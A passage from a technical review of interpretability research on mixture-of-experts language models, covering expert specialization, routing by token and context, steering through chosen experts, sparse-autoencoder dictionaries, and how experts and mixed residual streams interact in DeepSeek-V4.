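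Differences in scoring explain another apparent conflict. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe each expert in a sentence and reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most descriptions. Half of their test examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used a stricter test with 15 percent positives, where always answering "yes" scores 0.26. On this test, the earlier method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, while descriptions built from autoencoder features scored 0.49 and 0.60.

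Domains are easier to see in groups of neurons that cross expert boundaries. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons in six models by how much each contributed on text about subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of their top 6.25 percent of neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent.

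Neurons specific to one domain were still unevenly distributed, with 13 to 23 percent of experts holding 66 to 83 percent of them. The router tended to send text from that domain to those experts, but the same experts also served other domains. An analyst looking for "medicine" should therefore expect a recognizable set of neurons spread over several experts.

### Topic, token or syntax

There is also good evidence that experts respond to particular tokens and grammatical roles. *Self-Routing* (2026), which tests a router with no parameters of its own, lists the 20 tokens that each expert received most often across about 4.5 million positions of web text. From the middle layers onward, the experts' lists contained recognizable groups of punctuation marks, function words, numbers or word fragments. Function words and punctuation are the most common tokens in any text, so they tend to appear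 in such lists anyway, but the differences between experts still show specialization.

Herbst and colleagues describe many experts as performing narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, completing phrases after "and", or continuing chemical names. To support this view, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's outputs differed from the layer average. In late layers, the differences were largest with 5,000 clusters. But finer categories tend to give larger differences even for an expert that specializes in a topic, because merging categories can hide differences but not create them.

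Context also matters, at least beyond the first layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about code. The experts used in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar result for "bank" with a different router. The phrases "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" shared only 14 percent of all the experts they used at the first routing step, and the shared experts mainly handled function words.

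Wang and colleagues explain why no single category fits. The router is a linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states must receive similar scores. Routing follows whatever the hidden state represents most strongly in the directions the router uses, which could be a token, a grammatical role or a topic. They found that in deeper layers, unrelated texts could activate nearly the same experts while the model processed them, but different experts once it began generating text. The experts used on a prompt may therefore poorly predict those used for the answer.

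Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, separated the directions that a router uses from those it does not use. Information about language, token identity and position was mainly in the unused directions across six models, especially in the middle layers. They also recorded the highest-scoring expert for each token in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with the same sequence of nine experts had similar meanings, and one group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it.

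These sequences, called paths, describe a token's meaning better than a single expert does, but are far more specific. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine consecutive layers, so the model must treat tokens that share a path similarly at all nine. A path through four mixed streams would carry much less information.

### Forcing tokens through chosen experts

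An intervention shows that these paths affect the output. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), Athmaram, Rao and Ma raised the router scores of selected experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B during text generation. They routed a colon from a Python type annotation through the experts that normally handle colons in clock times. The share of digits in the generated text rose from 9 to 79 percent, compared with 2 percent for a random path.

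Topics were harder to control. A path built from Chinese religious words raised the probability of English religious words to only 0.8 percent, about seven times its level under a random path. A path for money also shifted probabilities without producing text about money. Of nine concepts, only religion and money had strong effects. Forcing the digit path for only the first four tokens was enough to make digits 60 percent of the output, perhaps because each digit makes another more likely.

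The effect also depended on the expert's weight. The intervention raised this weight to about 0.96, while the top expert's weight is normally about 0.42. With the weight set to 0.42, the religious experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.5 times its normal level, but at one eighth, an equal share among eight experts, they had no effect. A graph that records only which experts ran would leave out this dependence on weight, just as a graph of streams would be incomplete without the read and write weights.

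Athmaram and colleagues found no effect of the religion path on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They suspect that the model's always-active shared experts and many small routed experts leave no single expert with enough influence over a concept. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same combination, so expert labels may be less useful in that model than in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### The same dictionaries, with an extra label

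Researchers can still search the residual stream in the usual way when a model uses routing. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) releases sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts. For the mixture-of-experts models, it also includes wider dictionaries of 128,000 features, intended to capture finer distinctions.

A direct comparison of dense and mixture features is harder to interpret. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense model and a mixture model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Using a crosscoder on the third layers, they found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture. They conclude that the mixture's features are more specialized. But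 the features exclusive to the mixture were active more often than the shared ones, and one would expect specialized features to be active less often. The study did not examine what the mixture's exclusive features mean.

Knowing which experts the router chose can make a dictionary more accurate. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. For each token, they used only the dictionaries of the eight experts the router chose. The table shows the fraction of variance explained, first when the dictionaries reconstructed the experts' outputs and then when they predicted those outputs from the layer's input. Every version could use up to 32 features per token.

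| How the dictionary is chosen | Features stored | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| by expert | 65,536 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| by rank in the router's scores, wide | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| by rank in the router's scores, narrow | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| by expert, with numbers shuffled for each text | 65,536 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Each expert can write to at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing an expert's number already narrows down the possible directions. This explains part of the advantage, but Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much. They also did not measure whether people can interpret the features.

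A stream number doesn't narrow down directions in this way, because each block writes the same vector to all four streams. It could still help if the streams contained different features. A researcher could check this with the shuffling test by rescaling the streams to equal length, training a separate dictionary on each, and then repeating the training with the stream numbers shuffled for each text. Shuffling would not reduce accuracy in a fully blended model, and a larger loss of accuracy would mean that a stream number gives more information about a feature.

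### Separating the two designs in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 has both experts and mixed streams, and an analyst can keep track of both. If expert $j$ runs in sublayer $l$, its contribution to the streams just before sublayer $m$ is

$$C\,w_l^{\top}\,p_j\,E_j(r_l X_l),$$

where $C$ is the composite mixer between the two sublayers. The contributions of different experts remain separate terms after mixing. In a circuit graph, the edge from an expert simply gains the factor $p_j$.

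The designs also interact because the router reads the same combination of streams as the experts, so a difference between streams can change which experts run. Removing one stream might push an expert out of the top $k$ and abruptly change the block's output. The patching experiments by Peng and colleagues do not measure this effect because their model has no experts.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model's first few layers use a fixed hash function to assign experts from the token's ID in the vocabulary. The choice of expert in those layers therefore cannot depend on context or on what the residual streams contain. For example, "bank" goes to the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about money.

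If researchers find DeepSeek-V4 hard to interpret, comparing it with DeepSeek-V3 wouldn't show whether the mixing is the cause, because V4 also has different attention mechanisms and was trained with a different optimizer, Muon. The optimizer may itself affect where features lie. Wang and colleagues found that token states became more alike with depth in gpt-oss-20b, trained with AdamW, but not in Trinity-Mini, trained with Muon, though the two models also differ in other ways.

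A fair test needs four models trained on the same data, one for each combination of dense or expert layers and one or four streams. The difference between one and four streams in the dense pair would show how mixing alone affects the localization of features, and a larger difference in the expert pair would show that routing makes the effect worse. Kinoshita's published models already provide the dense pair. The expert pair would need only a few experts per layer at first, and researchers could train the same probes and sparse autoencoders on all four models.
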